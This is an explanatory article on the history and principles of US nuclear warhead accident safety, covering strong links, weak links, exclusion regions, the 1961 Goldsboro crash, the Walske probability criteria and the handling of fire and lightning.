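# Strong links, weak links and exclusion regions in nuclear warhead safety

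## How early warhead safety devices worked and where they failed

Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) is the design approach American engineers use to keep a nuclear warhead from detonating by accident. Sandia National Laboratories, which supplies the arming, firing and safety systems of US warheads, developed it from the late 1960s. In this design, an exclusion region is an enclosed volume around the components needed for detonation. A strong link is a rugged switch in its wall. A weak link is one of the needed components, designed to fail permanently in a crash or fire before the wall or the strong link gives way.

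ENDS replaced an older set of switches and sensors. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reports 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. Sandia's engineers still lost confidence in the older devices, mostly because of a few accidents in the 1960s.

A warhead fires in a sequence that begins when an arming signal lets electrical power through to the firing set, a unit that stores energy (commonly in a capacitor) and releases it in one pulse. A fuze determines when this happens. The pulse sets off the detonators, which set off a chemical high explosive, which squeezes a core of uranium or plutonium until a runaway nuclear chain reaction begins. If any step fails, the warhead will not produce a full nuclear explosion, though the chemical explosive may still go off.

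### From removable cores to sealed pits

The first US weapons relied on physical separation for safety. Crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, often in the bomb bay on the way to the target. A crash before then could set off the high explosive, but there would be no capsule for it to compress. In February 1950, for example, a B-36 bomber developed mechanical trouble over British Columbia, and its crew dropped their weapon over the Pacific before bailing out. Four similar accidents followed that year. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, judges that the early ones carried no risk of a nuclear detonation because the capsules were not in the weapons.

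William Stevens, who spent three decades on weapon safety, mostly at Sandia, called the safety provided by keeping the nuclear capsule separate from the weapon absolute rather than probabilistic. It held in every conceivable situation except deliberate unauthorised action, and even then someone would have had to get the capsule from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which kept custody of it. Some later designs used motor-driven screws to insert the capsule in flight, and Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, considers these highly but not absolutely safe.

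Sealed-pit weapons, which entered the stockpile in the late 1950s, no longer kept the nuclear core, or pit, separate from the high explosive. The pit was sealed inside the explosive at the factory and stayed there. The military wanted this design because it used scarce nuclear material more efficiently, needed less maintenance, and was ready for a surprise attack that planners feared would leave no time for assembly. But because the weapon was always complete, it could always explode, and safety now depended on electrical switches staying open.

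In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the risk of an accidental detonation as a "negligible factor", because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first, and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Both statements appear in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The collection also includes a more cautious Sandia study from 1959, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, who thought that weapons kept ready for use could not be absolutely safe and that safety was therefore a matter of "playing percentages".

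### Switches and sensors

The ready/safe switch (also called an arm/safe switch) was part of the firing circuit. When it was set to "safe", an air gap between its contacts blocked any firing signal. In most of these switches, a small motor powered by the aircraft's own 28-volt supply moved the contacts. When a crew member moved a control in the cockpit, current flowed through a wire to the bomb and the motor closed the contacts.

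A motor of this kind runs on 28 volts from any source, so in a wreck, a loose or shorted wire could supply the voltage as well as the crew could. Weaver adds that a crew member might bump the control or play with it out of boredom. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, describes an internal Sandia film in which an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which a ready/safe switch had operated inadvertently. Nobody can turn that count into a failure rate without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but it is still a lot of failures for a device that was supposed to keep a hydrogen bomb inert.

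An environmental sensing device closed its part of the circuit only when it sensed the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch or the air pressure at a certain height. This is a fairly good test on a missile, because a warhead that falls off a trailer gets a jolt but not the long, steady push of a rocket motor. The test is much weaker on a bomb, because a bomb that tears loose from a broken aircraft falls through the same air as one the crew released on purpose.

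An accident could trigger the switch by supplying the right voltage, or the sensor by creating the right physical conditions, because neither device required an input that only a deliberate order could produce.

### Goldsboro, 1961

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The bomber had been on airborne alert and was returning to Seymour Johnson Air Force Base with fuel pouring from its right wing when the pilot lost control at around 10,000 feet. Both bombs left the aircraft as it broke up. Five of the eight crew survived.

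Both bombs had pins that held their arming rods in place, with a lanyard running from the pins to the cockpit so that the crew could pull them. The twisting airframe pulled the lanyards instead. Once the pins were out, each bomb's fall withdrew its rods, as in a real drop, and that started the arming sequence. A Sandia engineer sent to the site, Bickelman (1961), in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, recorded how far each weapon got:

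| Device | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Came out | Came out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full time | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds, at impact |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Dial showed "arm", but the contacts had never closed |

Weapon 1 landed upright, with its parachute in the trees and its nose about 18 inches into the soil. The pressure-sensing switch had also closed. When the bomb hit the ground, its impact fuze sent the firing signal, but the arm/safe switch was still at "safe" and prevented a detonation.

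In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised the nuclear weapons safety department at Sandia, reviewed the 1961 accident and counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. According to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013), one had no effect in the air and the aircraft's breakup had disabled two more. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a catastrophe. Jones thought the mechanisms were "not complex enough" for airborne alert duty and that a short circuit at the switch would have been "bad news — in spades". His memo became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

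The engineers on the scene in 1961 did not write as if the accident had come close to a nuclear detonation. Bickelman concluded that the safety features of both bombs had operated normally and that the "primary safing device" had worked as intended. In the Sandia film, one engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others could say that every switch but one operated.

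The two camps agree on the facts of weapon 1 but differ over how much credit the last switch deserves. Jones has the stronger case. The bomb's protections were not really separate, since the aircraft's breakup pulled the pins and the fall then operated everything downstream of them. The one device that held was of a type known to have operated on stray voltage, and the aircraft's wiring was being torn apart. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, attributed the escape to "literally the failure of two wires to cross". That may be too strong, since there is no evidence that a live wire came near the switch and no one can say how likely that was, but the design did not rule it out.

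Weapon 2 has caused more confusion. Its crater, five feet deep and nine feet across, at first convinced people at the site that the high explosive had gone off, and a 1987 Sandia review quoted by Wellerstein still describes an explosion. Bickelman's team dug up the parts and found that the explosive had not gone off, which is much stronger evidence. The switch has also caused confusion. Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014), which was based on a National Security Archive release, reported that the weapon could have detonated if the shock had not damaged the switch contacts. The Archive's updated page now says that weapon 2 was not close to detonation. The table supports this, since it shows that the timer stopped early and the high-voltage battery never fired, which left the firing set with no energy to release.

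The same kind of switch that had just kept weapon 1 from detonating was also in weapon 2, where the result is still troubling because the impact turned the switch's indicator to "arm" without any electrical signal.

The lanyards were also a known weakness. General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command, had wanted to get rid of them in 1959. A modification to remove them was under way when the B-52 crashed, but it had not yet been made to these two bombs.

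### Fire and wreckage together

Weapon 1 landed almost undamaged at Goldsboro, but fire damaged the weapons in a later accident at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana. On 8 December 1964, B-58 bombers were taxiing there during an alert exercise. Jet blast from the aircraft ahead, ice, and the bomber's own engine power in a turn pushed one of them off the taxiway. Its landing gear grazed a concrete light base and hit a concrete electrical manhole box, and the aircraft caught fire with five nuclear weapons on board. Parts of the weapons burned, but the contamination stayed close to the wreck.

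The official account mentions no arming device that operated, but the accident showed how many kinds of damage can occur at once. Safety analysts at the time mostly modelled one hazard at a time. They assumed, conveniently, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short to ground would leave the weapon a dud. Plummer and Greenwood call this a "fatal flaw", because the analysts were relying on the accident to make a safety device out of charred insulation and melted solder. If a crash crushes two cables together, fire then burns off their insulation, and a nearby battery is still live, the damage makes a connection where the analysts expected a break. Sandia's later tests on burned components supported this concern. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, concludes that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in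 the same accident, possibly in the worst order.

Two more crashes made the subject public. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland, and the fire destroyed all four of its weapons. The Pentagon ended the airborne alert the next day.

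### What "safe" means

At Palomares the explosive detonated without producing a nuclear yield, which is the outcome one-point safety is meant to ensure. Implosion requires the explosive to go off in a closely timed pattern all around the core, but a crash or a bullet will normally set it off at one spot. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation that starts at one spot has almost no chance of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

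One-point safety protects only against explosive that goes off wrongly, though people often cite it as proof that a bomb can't go off by accident. Wellerstein points out that it is irrelevant to Goldsboro, where the danger was that the firing circuit would fire the detonators as designed. ENDS provides the separate protection a bomb needs against electronics that work correctly at the wrong time.

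Security and use control deal with people who mean to do harm, whereas accident safety deals with fires, falls, lightning and mistakes. Security means keeping a weapon out of the wrong hands with guards, fences and vetted staff. Use control is meant to stop whoever holds the weapon from setting it off if security fails. Its best-known device is the permissive action link, a coded lock that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Even an excellent coded lock may not protect against a short circuit in the wiring beyond it.

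All of these measures must also let the weapon work when the President orders its use. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, insiders call this pair of demands the "always/never rule", because the weapon must always work when ordered and never otherwise. The two demands conflict, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a switch fails to close on command once in 1,000 tries and closes by itself in one accident out of 1,000. Suppose also that the weapon uses two of these switches, and that they fail independently.

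- Wired side by side, so that either can complete the circuit, they leave the weapon a dud only once in a million tries. But an accident can now close either one, so the chance of an unwanted closure doubles to about 1 in 500.
- Wired one after the other, so that both must close, they bring the unwanted closure down to one in a million accidents, and the duds go up to about 1 in 500.

The early designers cared most that a weapon would always work when used. Nuclear material was so scarce in the 1940s that Los Alamos, which designed the first bombs, wanted fewer than one dud in fifty thousand uses, and it duplicated parts to meet that goal. Each switch added for safety looked like one more part that could stop the weapon from working, and this objection later slowed the installation of better devices.

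### The principles that followed

Sandia's answer rests on three principles and a supporting condition. *Isolation* means keeping any energy that could operate the weapon away from the components needed for a detonation. *Incompatibility* means that the isolation opens only in response to a kind of signal that an accident will not produce by chance. An accident could produce 28 volts or a long fall, so neither is a suitable signal. *Inoperability* means that an essential component fails, predictably and permanently, before the isolation does. *Independence*, the supporting condition, means that no single cause, such as the breakup of an aircraft, can defeat more than one of the protections.

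In rough outline, a finished weapon has an energy barrier, in effect a tough metal enclosure, around an exclusion region that contains the firing set, detonators and explosive. Power can enter only through the strong links, which form part of the barrier until they open. Each strong link opens only for one long pattern of pulses, its unique signal, and most lock up if the pattern is wrong. At least one component inside the region is a weak link, such as a capacitor containing a material that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fuel fire, the barrier and strong links hold at first while heat passes through and destroys the capacitor. If the fire lasts long enough to breach the barrier, stray current can get in, but by then the weapon can no longer fire its detonators.

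## Normal and abnormal environments

A warhead's safety features must work in a wide range of conditions, which American designers divide into two groups. In a normal environment, such as a storage bunker or a bomber on a routine flight, the weapon must be both safe and reliable. In an abnormal environment, such as a crash or a fire, the weapon need not work but must stay safe.

The division between normal and abnormal environments only roughly follows how violent the conditions are. A missile launch is harsh but normal, because the warhead has to work afterwards. A fall from a trailer may put less stress on the same warhead and still count as abnormal.

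Each type of weapon has a document called the stockpile-to-target sequence, which specifies these environments. *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (Department of Defense, 2020) also uses "stockpile-to-target sequence" for the events the document covers, from taking the weapon out of storage, through assembly, testing and transport, to delivery on the target. A companion document, the military characteristics, sets out what the weapon must be able to do and normally contains the numerical safety limits. Donnell notes that both documents are negotiated while the weapon is in development, so "normal" partly means the conditions in which the military and the designers have agreed the weapon must work.

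The Department of Energy's official definition, *Abnormal Environment*, says that in the department's work on nuclear explosives, an environment is abnormal if nobody expects it to occur. Under the Defense Department's definition, an environment is abnormal if nobody expects the weapon to stay fully reliable in it. A fire is abnormal under both definitions, but a small fault that happens fairly often can be abnormal under only the Defense Department's.

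### The Walske criteria

Before 1968, a typical requirement limited the probability of an accidental detonation to one in a million without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Stevens gives an example, adapted from the requirements for the W66 antiballistic missile warhead, that covered random component failures during storage, transport, handling and maintenance.

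Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic energy, worked out what one reading would imply. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk was about one in 100, which nobody in authority could accept. Sandia's engineers had in fact been aiming for one in a million per accident. In a letter of 14 March 1968, Walske set separate limits for the two kinds of environment:

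- In normal environments, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per accident or exposure.

Both limits cover detonations caused by malfunctioning components when the weapon has received no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. They apply to a bomb until it receives the pre-arm signal, and to a missile warhead until launch. A looser limit of one in 10,000 covers a warhead between launch and its final arming signal. For a country with 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal environments puts the total risk at about one in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetimes.

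Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to add to development time or cost, which suggests he did not think they would require new hardware. They are still essentially the US standards. The current wording, which Donnell quotes, applies the second limit to each "credible" accident, so somebody now has to judge which accidents are credible.

The second limit is the chance of a detonation once an accident has happened. According to Weaver, some agencies in the 1960s had instead included the probability of the accident itself, which makes the same weapon look much safer. As a hypothetical example, suppose one weapon in 1,000 is in a crash during its lifetime. If the limit were one in a million per lifetime with the crash probability included, a weapon that detonated in one crash out of 1,000 would pass, even though its chance of detonating in a crash would be 1,000 times what Walske's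 limit allows.

The accident rate also depends on decisions that the designer does not control. When the Pentagon ended airborne alert after the Thule crash, a given bomb immediately became less likely to be in an accident, but it was no safer in a fire. A conditional limit covers how the bomb behaves once an accident happens, so it still applies if the military later changes how it operates.

The rule for one-point safety needed the same correction. Stevens recalls a case in which the chance of a nuclear yield was about one in 1,000 if the high explosive went off at one spot. Under the older understanding, an analyst could multiply this by a one-in-1,000 chance of a detonation there and get one in a million. The 1968 version requires that, if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a significant yield be no more than one in a million.

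### Why nobody could check the number

The accident record could not show that a weapon met the second limit. Even if each of the 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 had been a fair test of the same design, the absence of a nuclear detonation would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true risk as high as about 9 per cent per accident. Supporting a limit of one in a million this way would take about three million accidents without a detonation.

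Calculating the probability of an accidental detonation did not look much more promising. Stevens, who ran the nuclear safety department that Sandia set up in 1968, had seen analyses that put it as low as 10⁻¹¹, although no data supported the individual numbers that went into them. His staff tried to find out how hard an honest analysis would be. To avoid using classified drawings, they drew up the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switching functions roughly like those of early nuclear weapons. They then ran a program on Sandia's fastest scientific computer to look for ways the circuit could fail dangerously. The preliminary results suggested far too many potential failure paths for anyone to examine.

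The project, called HOTPOINT, used a stand-in circuit, so its results don't indicate how likely any real weapon was to go off. It showed that even a fairly simple set of switches could be too complex to analyze exhaustively. A crash can also add connections that are not on the drawing.

### The burned boards

Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia tested how common weapon materials behave under severe heat and other damage. The original goal was a handbook where designers could look up this behaviour, as engineers look up the strength of steel, but Stevens later called this goal naive. The researchers spent the first two years on bare samples, such as the plastic coatings of copper wires, then moved on to printed circuit boards encased in protective plastic.

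By early 1972, Sandia's engineers had enough evidence to abandon the idea that a circuit in a fire would behave in an orderly way. Every encasing plastic they tested charred over some range of temperatures and heating times, and they concluded that designers should expect the char to cause short circuits. Plastics contain a lot of carbon. When heated with little oxygen, as they may be inside a closed weapon, they decompose permanently and can leave a residue that conducts electricity. The engineers plotted this on what they called the Kepler curve, after the manager whose department did the work. It shows the resistance of typical insulation falling into a low-resistance zone as the temperature rises.

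A fire may well melt a weapon's solder and open a joint, but the circuit board around the joint can char and give the current another route. This undermined the assumption that melting solder would make a weapon safe in a fire.

A separate test checked analysts' assumption that a short to ground would leave the weapon a dud. Engineers sent a very high current through a ground circuit on an encased board. The current charred the plastic and splattered metal, creating conducting paths between circuits that should have stayed separate. A short to ground could therefore spread the fault.

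The W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb, used the same type of board and had just finished development. Sandia urged the government to halt production and recall the five or so units already built. Engineers then added fuses to the recalled units and to later ones to prevent such high currents.

Switches and cables were no more reliable than circuit boards. Weaver reports that an impact or a stray electrical signal could force a switch closed, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The safety department displayed damaged parts in a "burned board room" and showed it to Sandia managers and visiting defence officials.

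A room of charred parts was a good way to persuade officials, but it did not show how often a fire would connect the wrong two wires, and no published account gives an estimate. The older safety case depended on circuits going dead in an accident. Even without an estimate, a few clear examples of circuits that stayed live, or became live in new places, were enough to show that nobody could rely on this. Donnell concludes more generally that hardware may not provide safety in an accident unless engineers specifically designed it to withstand one.

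### Several kinds of damage, in any order

In early 1968 Sandia's management asked Tom Brumleve, a safety engineer who had been campaigning for reform, to work out how much effort should go into defining abnormal environments. Parker Jones, who wrote the Goldsboro memo the following year, helped him. Their work led to a task group and, about two years later, a report on accident environments.

A list of separate hazards can mislead because each hazard changes the part that the next one acts on. A new cable that would survive either a fire test or a crush test may still fail if it is crushed and then burned. In a hypothetical accident, a fire chars a cable's insulation, a falling beam crushes the cable, and the heat destroys the battery that could feed power into it. The damaged cable is harmless if the battery fails first, but if the battery fails last, the wires may touch through the char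 while the battery can still supply power. The final damage looks the same in both cases, so an investigator might not be able to tell from the wreck how close the weapon had come to detonating.

Fire, crushing, shock and stray power can occur in 24 orders, and they can overlap. Each can vary in strength and duration, and may reach one side of the weapon before the other. Accidents can also unfold slowly. In September 1980 a repairman in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and hit the missile, causing a fuel leak. The vapour exploded eight and a half hours later. The warhead was recovered intact. A safety analysis that treated the falling socket, the leak and the explosion as separate events would not have covered this accident.

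Assuming that everything happens together, or in the worst possible order, is pessimistic, since most accidents will be less severe. It is still a reasonable rule for designers, because they have no data to estimate how likely each order is, and the burned boards had discredited relying on favourable assumptions. But the rule requires somebody to know which order is the worst. This may be impossible for an ordinary circuit with hundreds of parts, so the rule is only practical if safety depends on a few parts that engineers understand well.

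### Unknown does not mean random

Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, describe the response of most weapon equipment in an accident as "unknown and unknowable". Treating a damaged circuit's behaviour as random, with every outcome equally likely and each fault independent of the others, would make a calculation possible, but they reject this approach because the design still makes some outcomes more likely than others. Designers can introduce such a bias when they assign wires within a cable, lay out a circuit board, choose materials or write a program.

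In a hypothetical flat cable with 12 parallel wires, one wire carries battery power, and two others should never both receive it. If a crash pressed the power wire against two of the other 11 wires, it could touch any of 55 pairs. If every pair were equally likely, the chance of touching the dangerous pair would be 1 in 55, or about 2 per cent.

However, crushed wires tend to touch their neighbours. If the two lines lie on either side of the power wire, they may be the pair that touches it in most crashes, and the figure of 2 per cent would understate the risk. If they lie at the far edge of the cable, they may hardly ever be that pair, and the figure would overstate it. Every weapon of that type would have the same cable, so the same bias would recur across accidents.

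With enough time and money, engineers could probably measure the bias in one cable. But Spray and Cooper argue that doing this for all the ordinary equipment in a weapon system would be prohibitively expensive, and that every later modification would mean more work. They therefore want engineers to concentrate careful analysis and testing on a few identified safety features, and to make the design safe whatever the rest of the equipment does.

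### A fault that nobody notices

Crashes and fires are easy to classify as abnormal, but Spray and Cooper's range of abnormal environments begins with a power supply running slightly out of specification. If a supply connected to a weapon ran slightly above its specified voltage for three weeks before anyone noticed, the environment would count as abnormal, even though nothing had burned or broken and the weapon would probably still work.

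Under the Defense Department's definition, a power supply drifting outside the specified voltage range is abnormal if the designers promised full reliability only within that range. Under the Energy Department's definition, it depends on whether anyone expected the fault, so it might not be abnormal if supplies of this kind often drift.

Whether an environment is classed as normal or abnormal matters because Walske's limit for abnormal environments is tolerable only if they are rare. If one weapon in 1,000 has an accident during its life, a design that just meets the limit adds a risk of one in a billion per lifetime, the same as the limit for normal environments. If every weapon has a bad power supply at some point, the same limit allows a risk of one in a million per lifetime. For 10,000 weapons that is one in 100, which Walske had set out to avoid. The criteria also do not specify whether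 three weeks of high voltage counts as one "exposure" or many.

It is sensible to treat any mild fault that is likely to be common as a normal environment, by writing a wider voltage range into the stockpile-to-target sequence and holding the weapon to the one-in-a-billion standard. This will not catch every case, because some faults are both unexpected and hard to see. Weaver describes a 2008 case at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, where a crew entered a Minuteman III silo to check a sensor that was giving bad readings and discovered that a fire had burned there unnoticed five days earlier. The fire had destroyed cables leading to the missile but had not damaged the warhead.

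A hidden fault can also begin a longer accident if it weakens a part that a later crash damages further. A mild fault is in one respect harder to guard against than a fire, because it may leave the weapon fully operable. A long fire should eventually destroy a weak link and leave the weapon unable to detonate, but a slightly high voltage may destroy nothing. Safety then depends on keeping that power away from the firing set for as long as the fault lasts.

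## Isolation by exclusion regions and energy barriers

Isolation keeps stray power away from the firing set. Donnell defines it as the predictable separation of weapon elements from compatible energy, meaning energy of a kind and amount that could make them work. For example, 28 volts was compatible energy for the motor in an old ready/safe switch, but it isn't for a component that needs a pulse of several thousand volts.

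Donnell calls a separation "predictable" only if it is certain, on the basis of properties that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify. A gap may happen to open between a battery and a dangerous wire in a burned circuit board, but it does not count as isolation, because nobody could have known that it would be there.

Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, suggests treating isolation as "first among equals", because incompatibility and inoperability both support it.

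### What the barrier must enclose

A component is detonation-critical if the weapon cannot produce a nuclear detonation without it. The explosive, the detonators and the firing set all qualify. One of two duplicate fuzes would not, because the other could still perform the same function.

The barrier has to enclose the firing set as well as the detonators. If it enclosed only the detonators, an accident could power the firing set, and its output would travel to the detonators along the normal cable.

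Sandia's analysts use a procedure that Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calls the inside-out approach. They begin with the simplest dangerous arrangement, such as explosive around nuclear material, and list every kind of energy that could set it off and every route that energy could take. They then add the next part of the design and repeat the exercise until they have covered the whole weapon.

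Each added part can make a new kind of energy dangerous. Brewer describes three groups of scenarios:

- In a "back door" scenario, energy sets off the explosive directly. One-point safety covers the case where this starts at a single spot.
- In a "side door" scenario, energy from somewhere other than the weapon's own firing supply operates the detonators.
- In a "front door" scenario, the firing set, or another internal source that can do the same job, operates them.

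The front door is the hardest to guard because a design with a firing set can convert ordinary electrical power into the unusual pulse that detonators need, which makes ordinary power compatible energy.

Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972), an early working paper on the new designs, defined the exclusion region to include both the firing set and the detonators. Only this small region had to respond predictably in an accident. The weapon would remain safe even if arming signals appeared at the region's inputs at the wrong time.

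This avoided the problem that the HOTPOINT project had failed to solve, because analysts could assume the worst about the wiring outside the barrier. However, it also makes a mistake about the barrier much more serious than one about any ordinary circuit.

### Conducting walls and leakage

Weaver describes the barriers as complete Faraday cages, which are closed shells of conducting material. An external electric field moves charges in the shell until their own field cancels it inside. A rapidly changing field, such as one from lightning, also drives currents in the outer surface that oppose its passage through the wall.

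How well a metal enclosure blocks an electromagnetic field depends on how fast the field changes. In aluminium, a field that alternates a million times a second falls to about 37 per cent of its strength with every 0.08 millimetres of metal, while one that alternates 10,000 times a second needs about 0.8 millimetres for the same drop. A wall 3 millimetres thick would block the faster field almost completely but let through about a fortieth of the slower one. Lightning contains both, and fields can also leak through a real enclosure's seams, joints and cable entries.

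Donnell accepts that every barrier leaks to some extent. The components inside must therefore be able to tolerate some leakage. To take made-up numbers, suppose a lightning current of 30,000 amperes flows along a metal case with an end-to-end resistance of 0.001 ohms. By Ohm's law, the voltage along the case is 30,000 × 0.001 = 30 volts, and some or all of it could appear between two points inside.

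A 30-volt leak through the case would run a 28-volt motor inside it, but would be 100 times too small to operate a component that needed 3,000 volts. The case lets the same voltage through in both examples, but the second component is much less likely to respond to it.

Donnell calls this energy incompatibility, and it determines both what designers must isolate and how much leakage they can allow. For example, Wolfgang says designers should avoid 440-volt, three-phase power as an operating signal because it is a common commercial supply. High voltage alone isn't enough, because static electricity can reach thousands of volts. The component should also need more energy than a static spark can deliver.

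The allowance has to be low enough for the most sensitive point inside the region. If 30 volts at the input of the firing set could start charging it, a 30-volt allowance is too high, even if the detonators do not respond to that voltage.

### One path that opens and many that must not

A completely sealed barrier would be very safe, but the weapon would never work. Donnell therefore distinguishes the design pathway, the route that intended energy takes into the region, from bypass pathways, which are all the other routes energy could take. The design pathway must open on command and otherwise stay closed, while bypass pathways must never open.

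Strong links control the design pathway. Brewer describes them as reversible isolation, which designers add wherever a barrier would also block the energy the weapon needs.

A bypass could be a hole in the wall, a charred strip of insulation, or an overlooked wire. The 1972 working paper requires the strong links to interrupt every conductor entering the exclusion region. It also requires that any monitoring currents be unable to operate critical parts. Optical fibres could avoid some of the problem because they can carry a signal through the wall without conducting electricity.

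Stray energy can get in through either the strong link or a bypass around it, so the two risks add up. If a strong link wrongly lets energy through in one accident out of 1,000, and a bypass independently opens in one out of 100, energy gets in during about 1.1 per cent of accidents. Making the strong link 1,000 times less likely to fail would only reduce this to about 1 per cent. Bypasses are also harder to test, because a bypass may not exist until the accident creates it, while engineers can operate a strong link repeatedly on a test bench.

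### A lightning strike

When lightning strikes the outer case of a warhead during transport, the current spreads over the metal and flows to ground. If the case is continuous, most of the current stays on the outside, and the interior remains isolated.

Some current may also travel along a cable to an open strong link. Isolation still holds if the gap in the switch can withstand the voltage. If the voltage is high enough for a spark to jump the gap, energy gets past the strong link even though the switch has not moved. Designers therefore have to consider how much voltage can reach the strong link as well as what would make it operate.

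A weaker field leaks through the seams at the same time. This is tolerable if the field stays too weak to trigger a response in the components inside.

A lightning strike may also damage the hardware. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) gives a general example in which one strike shorts one part of a system, burns another, melts a third and moves a fourth into an unsafe position. A barrier that kept out the lightning might have a burned seam when the next stray current arrives, so the analysis must be repeated for the damaged barrier.

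### A puncture

A barrier can be punctured before any electricity is involved. In a truck crash, for example, a steel bar might hit the barrier. If the bar only dents the wall, isolation holds as long as the dent has not pushed conductors together inside.

If the bar goes through the barrier, it makes a hole. An empty hole a few centimetres wide lets in little of the field from lightning, whose wavelengths are mostly hundreds of metres or more. A live wire reaching through the hole would be far more serious. Even with no wire nearby, the barrier no longer provides isolation in Donnell's sense, because nobody can predict what else will reach the opening during the accident.

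This doesn't mean the weapon is about to detonate. Weaver notes that designs nest barriers inside one another, so an inner one may still be intact. The bar may also have destroyed a detonation-critical component, in which case stray power can no longer detonate the weapon. The worst case is that the bar opens every barrier but leaves the detonation-critical components working. Donnell warns that a very severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous, and a harder blow that crushed the firing set could be safer than one that only made a hole.

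### Assembly and disassembly

Workers have to open the barrier to build a warhead or take it apart. In its *Nuclear Explosive Safety Study Functional Area Qualification Standard* (2004), the Department of Energy expected safety reviewers to be able to identify when this work breaches a barrier, and when strong links are missing or could be bypassed. Brewer recommends the inside-out approach for this work too, since a partly assembled weapon resembles an intermediate step in that analysis.

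Removing parts from a warhead can reduce the danger or increase it. Removing the firing set takes away the usual path for electrical power to reach the detonators, but it may leave workers next to exposed detonator cables. The danger therefore does not necessarily rise or fall steadily as the work goes on.

Under the Department of Energy's current rules, *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), controls on the building and the work must compensate when a weapon's own safety design is not intact. Workers may not have unauthorised energy sources in the area. Equipment that applies energy to the weapon must limit it to a known, safe level, and testers connected to the weapon's circuits must use the lowest currents and voltages needed for the test.

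Electrical equipment that touches the weapon without connecting to its circuits needs at least two independent features to isolate it, and these must allow for faults and lightning. One accepted method is to reduce leakage to a "defined safe value" and check it every year. The reasoning is the same as for a finished warhead, but here engineers must control leakage from a tool or a lamp.

People also provide some of the protection that the barrier otherwise would. For weapons with conventional high explosive, which is easier to set off than the newer insensitive kind, close two-person coverage begins when workers open the explosive's container. Both people must watch every operation, and nobody may be alone within about six feet of the assembly. Someone reads each step aloud, and the workers carry it out and record it before moving on. If the weapon is in a condition that no written procedure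 covers, they must stop and leave it safe and stable.

This two-person coverage ends once the weapon reaches a state in which it needs unique signals, coded signals or the physical conditions of a real delivery to detonate. During disassembly, coverage begins when the weapon leaves that state. The two people can therefore step back at roughly the point when the hardware can again distinguish intended energy from other energy.

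Lightning remains a problem indoors. Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and disassembles all US nuclear weapons, has about 60 lightning storms a year, according to a 1996 study cited in Nextgov's *NNSA looks to map lightning before it strikes* (2016). The steel in the plant's reinforced concrete acts as a Faraday cage around a whole room, which reduces the voltage inside but does not eliminate it. Workers therefore also have to keep weapons away from metal that could carry current, or put insulation in between.

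Every pipe that enters such a room is a possible bypass, so engineers bond the pipe to the wall to give current an easy path to ground. In April 2022 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2022), an independent federal body that oversees safety at these plants, reported that one of its staff had found the bonding clamp for a newly installed sprinkler pipe disconnected. A later analysis attributed this to an incomplete list of work in the design change. A room-sized barrier can therefore lose part of its protection through a paperwork error, without a crash or fire, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

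### Why isolation fails in a long fire

Thermal insulation can delay heating in a fire, but it cannot keep heat out indefinitely. In a hypothetical model, a fire burns at 1,000 °C around a weapon that starts at 20 °C, and the difference between the two temperatures halves every hour. The inside of the weapon reaches 500 °C in just under an hour. Insulation that lets heat in half as fast extends this to just under two hours. If the strong links stop being dependable at 500 °C, better insulation only increases how long a fire must last to heat them to that point.

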